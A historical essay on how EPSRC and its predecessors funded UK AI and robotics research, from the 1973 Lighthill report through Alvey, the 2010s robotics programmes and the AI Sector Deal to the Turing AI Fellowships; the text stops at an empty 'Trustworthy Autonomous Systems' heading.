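# The history of EPSRC's funding of artificial intelligence research

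## What is EPSRC, and why does AI fall to it?

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the main public funder of research in engineering and the physical sciences in the United Kingdom. It gives grants, mostly to universities, for work in subjects such as chemistry, mathematics, materials and computing, and does no research of its own. It also pays for PhD training in these fields. Since April 2018 it has been one of nine bodies inside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. *Introduction to EPSRC strategy and application process*, by two EPSRC officials (Nicholson and Salisbury, 2017), put EPSRC's budget at £858 million, presumably for a single year. This was the largest budget of the seven research councils, followed by the Medical Research Council's £616 million.

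Artificial intelligence falls to EPSRC because EPSRC funds computer science. EPSRC groups its subjects into broad themes. According to Dowle of EPSRC, the theme for information and communications technologies covers computer science, communications, electronics and photonics. EPSRC listed robotics separately, in the engineering theme, with subjects such as control engineering and sensors.

The council's history explains some of this. UKRI's *Our history* begins in 1965, when the Science Research Council (SRC) took over a job previously shared by the Minister for Science and the Treasury. In 1981 it became the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), reflecting a growing emphasis on engineering. SERC's very wide field included astronomy, biotechnology, space research and particle physics. After a 1993 government strategy called *Realising our Potential*, ministers split SERC by discipline,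 and EPSRC was established by Royal Charter in 1994. By then, public funding of AI in Britain was about thirty years old and had collapsed twice.

### Public money for AI before 1994

By the 1960s, Britain had AI research centres at Edinburgh, Sussex, Essex and Cambridge, according to the historical appendix to *AI in the UK*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee. Government money reached such universities through the SRC, whose Engineering Board treated AI as part of computer science. By the early 1970s, the SRC was receiving so many applications, from such different disciplines, that its head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for a general view of the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for hydrodynamics, with no background in AI. His report was meant to help the SRC decide on funding requests, according to the AI pioneer John McCarthy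 in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and he called the result a "highly personal view". The SRC published it in 1973 with replies from people in and around the field (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). Lighthill sorted AI into three categories by motive. Advanced automation aimed to build machines that would replace people at particular tasks, such as reading handwriting. Computer-based studies of the central nervous system used programs as models for biology and psychology. The third category, "building robots", lay between the other two. It covered devices that copied human abilities on a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks, and its main justification was what it might contribute to automation and brain science.

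Lighthill judged that automation and brain modelling had produced some respectable results, though far fewer than researchers had once expected. Robot-building, which was meant to connect the two, had produced so little that he doubted whether AI was a single field. Without that connection, the SRC could treat automation as a branch of computing and control engineering and brain modelling as a branch of biology, which would leave nothing to fund as AI.

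Lighthill identified one general cause of the disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster, so a method that works on a small puzzle fails on a real problem. Programs avoided this only when their makers built in a great deal of human knowledge about the subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer data.

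Lighthill expected little of significance from AI for another 25 years, and no general-purpose intelligent system before the twenty-first century, if at all. Stuart Sutherland at Sussex and Donald Michie at Edinburgh disagreed. They wanted to rename the robot-building category "basic research", and argued that Britain needed to invest heavily in it to compete. Both ran laboratories with a stake in the outcome, but Lighthill was an outsider, and his two months of work were not a strong basis for judging a whole field.

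The verdict still had a lasting effect. The archivists' overview that now accompanies Lighthill and colleagues' report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the SRC, lasting almost a decade. Researchers call this period the first "AI winter". The size of the fall in funding is unknown because, as the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee noted, governments of the day appear to have kept no systematic record of their spending on information technology research, let alone on AI.

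British funding for AI recovered in response to Japan's Fifth Generation Computer programme, which the Japanese government began in 1982 to build machines that could solve problems on their own. British industry asked for a similar effort, and a committee under John Alvey, an executive at BT, proposed one. The government accepted most of the proposal in April 1983 (Hansard, 1983). The Alvey programme was to cost about £350 million over five years and cover software engineering, large-scale microchips, the interface between people and machines, and "intelligent knowledge based systems".

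That last phrase meant AI. Luke Georghiou, one of the programme's official evaluators, recalls in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that leading AI academics coined it to avoid the taint of the Lighthill report. The name also fitted Lighthill's finding that programs worked when they held a lot of knowledge about their subject, though I doubt anyone chose it for that reason.

The £350 million covered four subjects, of which AI was one, so only part of the money went to AI. Universities were to do £50 million of the research, with the public paying the full cost, and companies were to do the other £300 million and pay half. The government's share was therefore about £200 million, which three departments were to find from their existing allocations. Opposition peers complained that Alvey's committee had wanted some £34 million more, because it had proposed that the government pay 90%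 of the cost of certain industrial projects. SERC funded the university side, while the Department of Industry supplied most of the public money and ran the programme. EPSRC would later also be a partner in programmes led by other bodies.

Alvey ended with mixed results. More than 5,000 people took part, and Georghiou and the other evaluators judged that it had largely met its technical aims and had taught companies and universities to work together. Its AI work achieved less than the other parts. The programme failed in its larger purpose, which was to rescue the British computer industry. The sector's trade deficit, which the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee cites, had passed £1 billion by 1984, too soon for a programme launched in 1983 to be much to blame. The programme's design is easier to fault. Ministers confined it to research that was some way from the market, and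 its managers bought British computers in bulk, a decision that the programme's director, Brian Oakley, later called "an expensive mistake". In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley concluded that support for research and development alone cannot build a high-technology industry.

The government had thought of Alvey as a single five-year programme, but Oakley's directorate had assumed that a second would follow and planned some work that made sense only over ten years. In 1988 the government turned down a successor and put its effort into ESPRIT, the European Community's programme for information technology. A second, milder AI winter followed. So when EPSRC opened in 1994, it inherited no national AI programme. AI was one computing subject among many, and its researchers competed for grants like everybody else.

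### How a proposal becomes a grant

Nicholson and Salisbury describe the usual route to an EPSRC grant in 2017. A university researcher sent EPSRC a proposal, with up to six pages on the research, two on the applicants' track record, and further statements on impact and cost. A portfolio manager on EPSRC's staff checked that the subject was within the council's remit and chose reviewers, mainly from a college of about 4,000 people. The proposal failed at that point if the reviews were unsupportive. Otherwise, the applicant answered the reviewers' criticisms, and the reviews and the answer went to a panel.

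The panel usually has 8 to 12 members and considers 40 to 80 proposals. It ranks them against one another rather than reviewing them afresh, and advises EPSRC on a cut-off below which no proposal deserves funding. An EPSRC theme lead then funds proposals in rank order, as far as the budget allows. Research quality is the primary criterion. National importance, likely impact, the applicants' ability and the management of resources also count, with no fixed weights.

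In applicant-led funding, also called responsive mode, nobody decides how much AI research the country should have. The total is the sum of the successful AI proposals. UKRI's *Area of investment and support* page for AI and robotics still invites such proposals at any time.

In strategic funding, the funder or the government first picks a subject and a sum, then asks for proposals. A recent call, UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, offers up to £10 million over two years for fundamental research on AI whose decisions people can explain. Experts still compare the proposals, but only those on the chosen subject are eligible.

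In its plan for 2016 to 2020, EPSRC aimed for a 60:40 balance between community-led and strategic work. Bournemouth University told its researchers in February 2017 that the target date was 2021 and that EPSRC meant to rely less on calls with a set topic and a deadline.

### Balancing Capability

EPSRC also tried to steer applicant-led money, though more gently, through a policy called Balancing Capability. It divided everything it funded into research areas, wrote a rationale for each, and labelled each one "grow", "maintain" or "reduce". In February 2017 it published updated rationales for all 111 areas.

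The labels referred to an area's share of EPSRC's portfolio. "Grow" meant EPSRC expected the share to rise, through special calls or the proposals researchers chose to send. "Maintain" meant watching the area and perhaps changing how researchers organised it. "Reduce" meant the share could shrink without harming EPSRC's wider goals. Shares have to add up to 100%, so if one area's share grew, another's had to shrink, even if the total budget rose.

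A label did not decide whether any single proposal was funded. Applicants had to consider EPSRC's strategies when they argued for the national importance of their work, and panels were briefed on those strategies, but national importance was secondary to research quality. The rationales probably mattered more inside EPSRC, where staff used them to decide on new calls and to bid for extra government money. Nicholson and Salisbury described them as suggestions about beneficial change, which researchers might or might not take up.

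UKRI's current *Area of investment and support* pages for AI technologies and robotics each give a rationale but no label. The AI page mentions "recent growth" in data-intensive methods, but that describes what had already happened and does not show which label EPSRC chose. It also advises university researchers to look for problems that companies have not noticed or cannot yet make profitable, rather than imitate industry. EPSRC worried that universities could not match companies on salaries, computing power or data.

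UKRI's *Evidence sources used to inform our research strategies* lists 13 sources for the AI rationale. They include submissions to a 2016 House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI, EPSRC's analysis of the 2014 national assessment of university research, a workshop on "future intelligent technologies", a Royal Society conference report on machine learning, and a website that tracks the market for IT jobs. Four sources date from 2017 and 2018. These reflect later revisions, since they include the government's AI Sector Deal and the Lords report, neither of which existed in February 2017. The list does not show how much weight EPSRC gave each source.

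### Why totals for AI differ

Figures for EPSRC's spending on AI vary, and they can all be correct, partly because they define AI differently. EPSRC's "AI technologies" research area mainly covers fundamental advances, and applications are counted under other subjects. A project that used machine learning to design a battery, for example, might appear under energy or materials. A count of "AI technologies" alone would then exclude it, while a search for "machine learning" in grant summaries would include it.

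A single grant can also span several research areas. Suppose a £1 million project is half AI and half robotics. One analyst may credit £500,000 to each area, while another may count the full £1 million as AI. If the second analyst also counts the full amount as robotics and then adds the two areas together, the grant is counted twice, as £2 million.

The largest differences between totals for EPSRC's AI funding probably come from whose money is counted. In February 2024, EPSRC announced an £80 million investment in nine AI research hubs. It also delivers the Turing AI Fellowships, a £46 million government investment, on UKRI's behalf, and it led a £33.7 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, which the Strategic Priorities Fund paid for. The robotics entry in UKRI's *Area of investment and support* lists four more hubs, for robots in hazardous environments, with £45.5 million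 from the UKRI Challenge Fund. Counting all of these investments, rather than only the nine AI hubs, raises the total from £80 million to £205.2 million.

UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for the four years from 2026 to 2030, and says the rest of its budget includes significant further AI investment. The £1.6 billion is therefore not EPSRC's AI budget, and it does not cover all of UKRI's AI spending.

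## Why did robotics come first in the 2010s, and what did the money buy?

EPSRC was already paying for robotics before ministers made it a priority. In August 2011 it formed a partnership with eight organisations that wanted machines able to act with little human direction, and together they asked universities for projects of up to five years. The partners included BAE Systems, Network Rail, the nuclear site operator Sellafield Ltd and two government bodies, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the UK Space Agency. David Willetts, the minister for universities and science, announced the results in May 2012. EPSRC's press release, *£16 million boost for UK robotics* (2012), gave a total of £16 million for 22 projects, with over £4 million in support from industry, some of it as access to laboratories, equipment and advice. It is unclear from the release whether the £16 million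 included the £4 million.

Most of the projects EPSRC gave as examples concerned vehicles or monitoring systems. Oxford was to work on groups of unmanned vehicles that could find their way without GPS, and King's College London on underwater vehicles that pool information when contact with the surface is poor. But "model building and learning" was one of the seven research areas in the call, and some of the money went to machine learning. Cambridge Department of Engineering's *£16M Boost for UK Robotics* describes a project led by Carl Rasmussen to help artificial agents learn and act in an uncertain world. It would build on Bayesian machine learning, in which a program revises probabilities as it receives data.

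Willetts also asked EPSRC, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Technology Strategy Board (the government's innovation agency, later renamed Innovate UK) to arrange a discussion about the field's future. The participants met in October 2012 and proposed new academic centres of excellence in robotics.

### Willetts's case for robotics

By then Willetts was drawing up a list of technologies for the government to back. He started from expert advice, including a Government Office for Science report that named 53 candidates, some of them very narrow. As he recalls in *The Eight Great Technologies 10 years on* (2023), he spent the summer of 2012 reducing this advice to a few priorities that a layman could understand. The Chancellor, George Osborne, presented the resulting list of eight in November and allocated £600 million to them in that year's Autumn Statement.

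AI was not on the list. The closest entries were big data, which received £189 million, and "robotics and autonomous systems" (RAS), which received £35 million, according to the government's *£600 million funding boost for science and research*. In 2023 Willetts described the big data entry as "AI and big data", but the original did not mention AI. For most of the decade, ministers supported intelligent machines under the heading of robotics.

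Willetts made the general case in a January 2013 speech, *Eight great technologies*. He argued that British governments had paid for pure science and kept markets flexible, but neglected the stage in between, when a technology is past basic research but still too uncertain for companies to invest in. He wanted to support "general purpose technologies", which many industries can use, and said this was different from backing particular companies. He accepted that some choices would turn out badly.

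Robotics suited this argument because it had so many uses that research was scattered across industries, and no large British company led the field. Someone had to coordinate the work, and government could at least bring people together. Willetts also claimed that Britain had a natural advantage in software and data handling. He gave the example of a planned European Mars rover that would use mainly British technology and be more autonomous than NASA's Curiosity. The coordination argument is more convincing, because strength in software was at least as good a reason to fund AI directly.

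### The £35 million and the 2013 equipment call

In July 2013 Willetts announced the results of an EPSRC call for research equipment, worth £85 million across three of the eight technologies. The Automotive Council's *Willetts announces £85m for three key technologies* (2013) lists £25 million for robotics and £30 million each for advanced materials and grid-scale energy storage. Universities added £8.4 million to the robotics share and industrial partners added £6 million, so the robotics investment can be reported as either £25 million or £39.4 million.

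In March 2015 the next science minister, Greg Clark, wrote in *Response to the Robotics and Autonomous Systems Strategy* that the government had invested £35 million in robotics equipment in 2013. That figure includes EPSRC's £25 million and another £10 million, which an infrastructure list in the Council for Science and Technology's *Science Landscape Seminar Series* shows went to the Natural Environment Research Council for a centre for marine robots at the National Oceanography Centre. The £35 million is therefore all the government money, from both councils, while the £39.4 million is EPSRC's part plus contributions from universities and companies. Adding the £10 million to the £39.4 million would give a total of £49.4 million. None of the government's share came out of EPSRC's normal budget, since the £600 million was additional to the protected science budget.

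Willetts had promised "centres of excellence" that would train people, give companies tailored support and help them meet one another. But the money was for capital, and EPSRC's share mostly strengthened existing laboratories. The list contains eight EPSRC investments. Imperial College London got a workshop for making tiny surgical robots, Leeds a national facility for building robotic systems, and Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities the "Robotarium", for studying how robots interact with people and their surroundings. The others went to Oxford, Southampton, Warwick, University College London, and a joint project at Sheffield and Liverpool.

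### Students, a strategy and a network

In 2014 EPSRC also opened four centres for doctoral training (CDTs) in robotics and related subjects, at Edinburgh, Bristol, Oxford and Loughborough. Clark put the government's investment at £20 million, and his department later told MPs it was £19 million, presumably the same sum before rounding. By 2016 some centres had about 100 applicants a year for around 10 places, according to evidence in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

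A national strategy followed in July 2014, when a group of academics and industrialists, set up with help from the Technology Strategy Board, published *RAS 2020* with eight recommendations. The most important was to create a leadership council of senior people from industry, universities and government to oversee the plan. Another was for the funding agencies to work together formally, so that an idea could move from basic research to a tested product without stalling between agencies.

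Clark replied for the government in a letter of March 2015. He agreed to create the leadership council and said he had asked officials to set it up. He also listed what EPSRC was funding: £40 million of research in robotics and closely related fields, a new £5 million grant to Oxford's Mobile Robotics Group, and up to £10 million, jointly with Jaguar Land Rover, for research towards a fully autonomous car. EPSRC had also just launched the UK-RAS Network to connect the eight equipment facilities and the doctoral centres. The network cost about £500,000, which was enough to organise meetings, publish papers and run an annual robotics week, but not to fund much research.

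### What Philip Nelson told MPs

Philip Nelson, an acoustics engineer from Southampton, was EPSRC's chief executive from 2014 to 2018. He later credited Willetts's intervention with a "sea-change", saying that clear national priorities had let the research councils direct their money and had brought EPSRC closer to robotics researchers. In May 2016 he gave evidence to the Commons committee's inquiry into robotics and AI. The committee had chosen the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy.

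In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Nelson said EPSRC had £30 million to £40 million currently invested in robotics and autonomous systems, and had funded about five doctoral training centres. Written evidence from Research Councils UK, which represented the seven councils, put EPSRC's robotics research area at £33.8 million, three times the 2010 figure. For comparison, Nelson said South Korea had spent $100 million a year for about ten years, and Japan had just put $350 million into robots that assist people.

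Those numbers probably understate the gap with South Korea. EPSRC's figure appears to be the total value of the grants running at the time, and such grants usually last several years, so EPSRC would have spent less than that each year. But EPSRC was not the only British funder. Clark had put the combined robotics portfolio of the research councils and Innovate UK at over £85 million.

Nelson proposed a national institute made up of about half a dozen research hubs across the country, each specialising in something Britain already did well, such as surgical robots or autonomous cars. Universities would compete to host the hubs and would have to bring industrial partners. EPSRC had recently used this model for quantum technologies, with four hubs. The institute would need new government money for five to ten years, and when an MP asked how much, Nelson said "hundreds of millions". Rob Buckingham,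 who had co-written *RAS 2020*, called that sum "peanuts" compared with the likely size of the industry.

The MPs also asked whether this would make the economy more productive. Nelson said that British industry used few robots, and cited a Copenhagen Business School study that found Britain had the most to gain from using more. But if British research was as good as the witnesses said, a shortage of research could hardly be why factories bought so few robots. When the committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked about this, Nelson said he thought some companies were failing to invest in innovation, and that he "would like to think" South Korea's research spending had led its industry to adopt robots. His answer is a weak basis for spending hundreds of millions on an institute if the purpose is to raise productivity.

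### The committee's criticisms and the government's reply

The committee reported in October 2016 and found government leadership "noticeably lacking". The government had no strategy for skills or investment in robotics and AI. *RAS 2020* did not count as one, since the government had neither asked for it nor formally adopted it. The leadership council, promised 19 months earlier, still did not exist. Buckingham attributed this to "a change of Government and a slight change of direction". The committee asked ministers to set up the council without delay and have it write a national strategy that included a national robotics institute.

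Some witnesses doubted that Britain was spending enough, and Research Councils UK worried about "isolated pockets of excellence" that did not add up to a national effort. ABB Robotics, which supplies industrial robots, told the committee that academics had driven *RAS 2020* towards advanced technology and that the group behind it had heard little from ordinary manufacturers. ABB had a commercial interest in selling robots to those manufacturers, but its objection is consistent with the low number of robots in British factories.

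The committee also repeated a claim that 80% of the money for British robotics research came from the European Union, attributing it to a calculation by the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. The council's *Science Landscape Seminar Reports* (2015) gives "approximately eighty per cent" only as a point raised in a seminar discussion, and shows no calculation. Other figures make the percentage look too high. Clark wrote that Britain had won just over €80 million from the robotics budget of the EU's previous seven-year research programme, while EPSRC alone had a £40 million portfolio. British researchers may have won more from other EU budgets. Several witnesses said they depended on European money, so the worry about losing it after the Brexit vote was reasonable even if the percentage was wrong.

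Before the report came out, the business department had told the committee that "things have moved on" since Clark's promise. It offered a cross-government meeting of senior officials and a robotics lead within the department instead of a council, and said the coming industrial strategy would help the field. The committee published the government's formal reply on 16 January 2017. The next day, the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's signal that it would consult experts on principles and regulation for AI, which the committee had also asked about.

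### The money of 2017

In February 2017 the government announced a further £17.3 million from EPSRC for robotics and AI in universities. Of this, £10.8 million was for two programme grants, which are large awards for a team's work over several years, and £6.5 million was for equipment. Although its headline was about AI, the press release, *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector* (2017), mentions two robotics projects, presumably the two programme grants. Manchester was to develop robots that could work on their own in hazardous places such as nuclear facilities, and Imperial was to work on tiny surgical robots.

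A much larger sum came from the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which the government launched that year with £2.6 billion for research on 20 national "challenges". One challenge, later called Robots for a Safer World, aimed to take people out of dangerous workplaces. The RAIN Hub, a research centre it funded, described it as a four-year, £93 million programme due to end in March 2021. UKRI's *Robots for a Safer World*, a directory of the programme's projects, gives £112 million over five years. One-year extensions probably explain most of the difference.

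Of this, £45.5 million went to the four university hubs for extreme environments. Two worked on robotics for nuclear sites. The National Centre for Nuclear Robotics, a consortium of eight universities, focused on radioactive waste, and the RAIN Hub focused on future nuclear operations. The third hub developed robots for long space missions, and the fourth, ORCA, developed robots to inspect and maintain offshore energy installations. Together, the hubs received more than EPSRC's entire robotics research area had been worth a year earlier.

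The hubs resembled Nelson's proposal but had a narrower purpose. There were four instead of six, and none was for surgery, manufacturing or driverless cars. They matched the areas where Willetts thought Britain had an advantage, including marine robots and dismantling old nuclear plants. He later traced the programme to the first robotics strategy.

Rosemberg, Vinnik and colleagues evaluated the programme for the consultancies Technopolis and Ipsos in *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023), treating the one-year extensions separately from the main work. *Impact Evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* (Puri, Urwick and colleagues, 2025) covered all 20 challenges. Robotics was only about 4% of that fund, so the fund's overall results are a poor guide to how the hubs performed.

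Willetts said in 2023 that the full benefits of backing robotics were "still to come through". He noted that Britain had 85 robots for every 10,000 workers, against 137 in France and 200 in the United States. This is a harsh test of EPSRC's spending, because he had never expected Britain to lead in factory robots, and hardly any of the money was meant to put robots in factories. Britain now has over 2,300 robotics companies, according to a government count that the science minister, Patrick Vallance, cites in *Response to the Smart Machines Strategy 2035*, but it is unclear how many of them benefited from these programmes.

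### How much reached machine learning?

The announcements did not separate machine learning from the rest of robotics, so nobody can give a total for it. Some of the money clearly went to machine learning, including Rasmussen's project at Cambridge. Oxford's robotics researchers, who received equipment, a doctoral centre and a £5 million grant, also worked on machine learning and computer vision. But the committee observed in 2016 that most robots still ran without any AI, so a robotics grant could easily involve none.

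The best evidence comes from a review of EPSRC's own portfolio by an independent international panel, which EPSRC assembled to look for gaps in robotics research and its funding. David Hogg, a computer vision and machine learning specialist at Leeds, led the panel. According to *Remaining alive to new opportunities in robotics*, an article in New Electronics, the panel called for stronger links between robotics, machine learning and computer vision, and for more activities to connect robotics and AI researchers. It also wanted a better balance of disciplines, including more work with fields outside computer science such as materials and control. A second article in the magazine, *Robotics week a call to arms*, seems to describe the same report and mentions 18 recommendations, including research facilities shared with industry and joint funding with other countries.

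The panel's request for those links suggests that the robotics money was not yet joining the two fields. Meanwhile, machine learning was advancing quickly outside these programmes. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, more than ten times the government's 2013 investment in robotics. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial told the MPs that companies like DeepMind were "hoovering up quality people". University researchers in machine learning still had no national programme of their own.

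## What changed when EPSRC joined UKRI in 2018?

EPSRC stopped being an independent body in April 2018, the same month that machine learning researchers got a national programme. Parliament had voted in 2017 to put the research councils into one organisation, UKRI, and ministers had separately decided to promote AI as an industry. As part of UKRI, EPSRC had more AI money to distribute, but ministers or UKRI had chosen what most of the extra money was for.

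### From chartered body to committee

The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* abolished the old EPSRC. It revoked the council's Royal Charter and gave its name to a committee of UKRI. The council's logo and seal were also to pass to UKRI, as "symbolic property". The section creating UKRI came into force on 30 March 2018, according to the Act's commencement notes. UKRI took over the councils' work on 1 April.

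EPSRC kept its field, engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI must let the council act for it there, but it decides which functions to delegate and can also exercise them itself. When UKRI has a published strategy, EPSRC must write a delivery plan. UKRI may change the plan before approving it, and EPSRC must then follow the approved version. UKRI's *How EPSRC is governed* still gives the council the job of prioritising budgets in its field. UKRI's terms of reference for council members (2023) describe them as advisers who may also have delegated decision-making powers.

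The change left the Secretary of State with clear powers to set aside part of UKRI's grant for a named council and to direct UKRI on how to allocate or spend the money. When using these powers, ministers must have regard to the Haldane principle, which the Act describes as funders deciding on individual research proposals after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review. The principle protects the choice between AI proposals, but a minister can still decide that the money should go to AI, as Willetts and Osborne had done for robotics in 2012.

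EPSRC's existence also became less secure, because a minister can now remove it from the list of councils by regulation, after a consultation. The Act does not allow this for Innovate UK or Research England.

### Bidding for central money

EPSRC's *Delivery Plan 2019* (2019) sets out a £1,094.9 million programme for 2019–20 under the new arrangement. Of this, £763.7 million was the council's research and innovation budget, £189.3 million was for scientific infrastructure and £23 million was overseas aid. The other £118.9 million came from the National Productivity Investment Fund, a government fund for housing, transport, digital infrastructure and extra research.

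EPSRC had to compete for much of that last sum. Several councils would agree on a subject and bid to a central fund, and one would lead the programme if the bid succeeded. According to the plan's foreword, EPSRC had "won" over £400 million this way, including support for 650 doctoral students and 80 innovation fellows. The central funds that mattered most for AI were the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which paid for the robotics hubs, and the Strategic Priorities Fund, an £831 million investment that UKRI designed partly to address gaps in research funding.

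After EPSRC joined UKRI, it became hard to separate its AI funding from that of other councils. For example, the Strategic Priorities Fund supplied £39.3 million for a programme called AI and Data Science for Science, Engineering, Health and Government. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, delivered the programme, and five councils took part, including EPSRC and the Medical Research Council. EPSRC's plan gives only the total for all of UKRI, not EPSRC's share.

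### The Hall-Pesenti review

AI became a named priority in its own right in 2017. In January, a government industrial strategy paper identified it as a major opportunity, and in March the government announced an independent review of how the AI industry could grow. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, led the review, which this time did not cover robotics. They published their report on 15 October, according to the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017).

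The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists 18 proposals, most of them about data, skills and the use of AI by companies and public services. Hall and Pesenti asked for at least 200 more PhD places in AI at leading universities, with the number growing every year. They wanted industry to sponsor a master's programme with a first intake of 300. They also proposed an international fellowship scheme, the Turing AI Fellowships, with a fund for recruiting people from abroad.

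Three of the 18 recommendations were specifically about research. One was to make the Alan Turing Institute the national institute for AI as well as data science, and to open it to more than its five founding universities. Another was about licensing universities' inventions. The third, the only one to name EPSRC, asked it to work with the Turing Institute and two other bodies to coordinate researchers' demand for computing power and negotiate on their behalf. The review did not propose a large new programme of AI research grants. It seems to treat Britain's shortage of trained people as a bigger problem than any shortage of research projects, as one would expect from a review of how to grow an industry.

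### How much of the Sector Deal was new?

In November 2017 the government made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" in its industrial strategy. It then negotiated an agreement with companies and universities. Greg Clark, by then business secretary, and Matt Hancock, the digital secretary, launched the agreement on 26 April 2018.

The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* puts the package at up to £0.95 billion, with £342 million from existing budgets and £603 million in "newly allocated" funding, which included contributions from industry and universities. In its launch announcement, the UK government (2018) put its own newly allocated money for AI research at more than £300 million, about a third of the package, and new private investment at almost £300 million.

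The older money was probably all EPSRC's. The deal lists £300 million that EPSRC had allocated to research in "data science and AI" and £42 million of EPSRC funding for the Turing Institute, which add up to exactly £342 million. It also lists £83 million for 159 grants in EPSRC's "artificial intelligence technologies" research area, an average of about £520,000 each. This £83 million was presumably part of the £300 million.

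Some of the "newly allocated" money was already publicly known. The government counted the £93 million for robots in dangerous workplaces among its commitments, although, according to the deal itself, the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics had recently won a £36 million grant for offshore robotics. The clearest addition to EPSRC's support for AI was £100 million for PhD students.

### What EPSRC planned for itself

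The 2019 delivery plan covered AI mainly under "Connected nation", one of 12 priorities, alongside cyber-security and communications networks, rather than in its own chapter. The plan promised a review of British AI research, leading to an investment strategy, and named AI as a possible subject for a new centre to help turn research into products.

The sums show how far EPSRC was now working to other people's priorities. The section on digital technologies lists two new AI-related calls of EPSRC's own, £4 million for natural language processing and £4 million for software engineering. It also lists £100 million for doctoral centres, £50 million for the Turing fellowships and the £39.3 million from the Strategic Priorities Fund. EPSRC continued to award ordinary grants for AI, so the £8 million was not all that it spent by its own choice. Natural language processing was a good subject to pick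 three years before ChatGPT, but £4 million was a small amount to put into it.

EPSRC also committed itself to "trustworthy and accountable data, AI and autonomy". It complained that developers were deploying autonomous systems without users understanding how the systems made decisions, and it wanted decision-making methods that people could verify. This was close to a research agenda for AI safety, although the stated aim was to get industry and the public to adopt the technology.

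### The doctoral centres

The £100 million paid for 16 centres for doctoral training at 14 universities, with two each at University College London and Edinburgh. According to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*, project partners added £78 million and the universities £23 million. Over 300 organisations took part, including the NHS, AstraZeneca and Google. Most of the centres applied AI to a particular field, including four in medicine, two in the environment and one in music at Queen Mary University of London. David Hogg, who had led EPSRC's robotics review, ran the Leeds centre for AI in medical diagnosis.

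The government announced this money more than once. The Sector Deal included it in April 2018, and universities announced their centres in February 2019. That October, ministers presented the money again as part of a £370 million plan for PhDs in AI and the biosciences, as Times Higher Education's *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (2019) pointed out. The first 200 students started at about that time.

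Official figures for student numbers also differ. UKRI expects the centres to train around 1,000 people over eight years, while the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) gives 1,000 new PhDs over five years. Both figures can be right if the centres take 200 students a year for five years and each student needs four years to finish. But then only about 800 would be studying at any one time. In the Sector Deal, the government had promised at least 1,000 government-supported places at any one time by 2025, so it would have needed to count students outside the centres to keep its promise.

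One of the 16 centres, run by King's College London and Imperial College London, was plainly about safety. Its subject was "safe and trusted" AI, and in King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), "safe" means that someone can give an assurance about how a system will behave. The students were to work on model-based AI, in which a program reasons from an explicit description of its world. It is easier to give assurances about such programs than about neural networks, but a focus on them leaves out much of the AI that people now worry about. A centre at Bath covered accountable and transparent AI, a subject closer to ethics and governance than to verification. It planned to train at least 60 students from engineering, social science and policy, according to the University of Bath (2019).

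UKRI held a second competition in 2023, offering up to £117 million for centres that would each admit students every year for five years. The first intake was set for 2024–25, so the last students should finish in about 2033. Panels met in April 2023, and UKRI invited 32 groups to submit full proposals, including a York team that wanted to train people in the lifelong safety assurance of autonomous systems (UKRI, 2023). UKRI awarded the full £117 million to 12 centres at 16 universities. The investment dates from October 2023, according to a ministerial letter from the government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2024).

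UKRI does not appear to have published a formal evaluation of either round. It did publish notes of a July 2022 meeting at which people from the first centres compared experiences (UKRI, 2023). They recommended journal clubs, retreats and group projects with companies, and found that having two supervisors worked well if both understood how a cohort-based PhD was supposed to run. This advice is sensible, but we cannot tell from it whether the graduates stayed in British research, or whether they would have done AI PhDs anyway.

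### The first Turing AI Fellowships

The fellowships were meant to keep strong AI researchers in British universities and attract others from abroad. EPSRC had expected £50 million for them in 2019, but the government later put the figure at £46 million. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists 30 fellows, appointed in several rounds. Five came from the first round, which the Turing Institute ran in 2019. In November 2020, UKRI announced 15 "acceleration" fellows, who were mid-career researchers with five-year awards. Five "world-leading" fellows followed in October 2021, with larger packages for each to build up a research centre.

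Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, added £20 million to double the number of world-leading fellows. Two more received awards in October 2023 and three in October 2024. The government was already using the £46 million figure in May 2021, before any world-leading fellows had been announced, so the extra £20 million probably brings the total to £66 million. UKRI added a further group to the scheme in 2026.

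Judging by the titles and keywords, a handful of the 30 worked directly on making AI safe or reliable. Yarin Gal at Oxford had a project on "safe and robust AI", and Ivan Tyukin at King's worked on AI whose behaviour can be provably certified. Philip Torr at Oxford and Adrian Weller at Cambridge worked on robust and trustworthy machine learning. Most of the others had different aims, such as designing molecules, treating cancer or analysing astronomical data. The government expected acceleration fellows to think about safety and ethics at every stage, whatever their research topic.

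The government's 2021 list of achievements includes the fellowships, but records only that the scheme existed and what it cost. A better measure of success would be how many fellows would have left Britain, or moved from universities to companies, without the award.

### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

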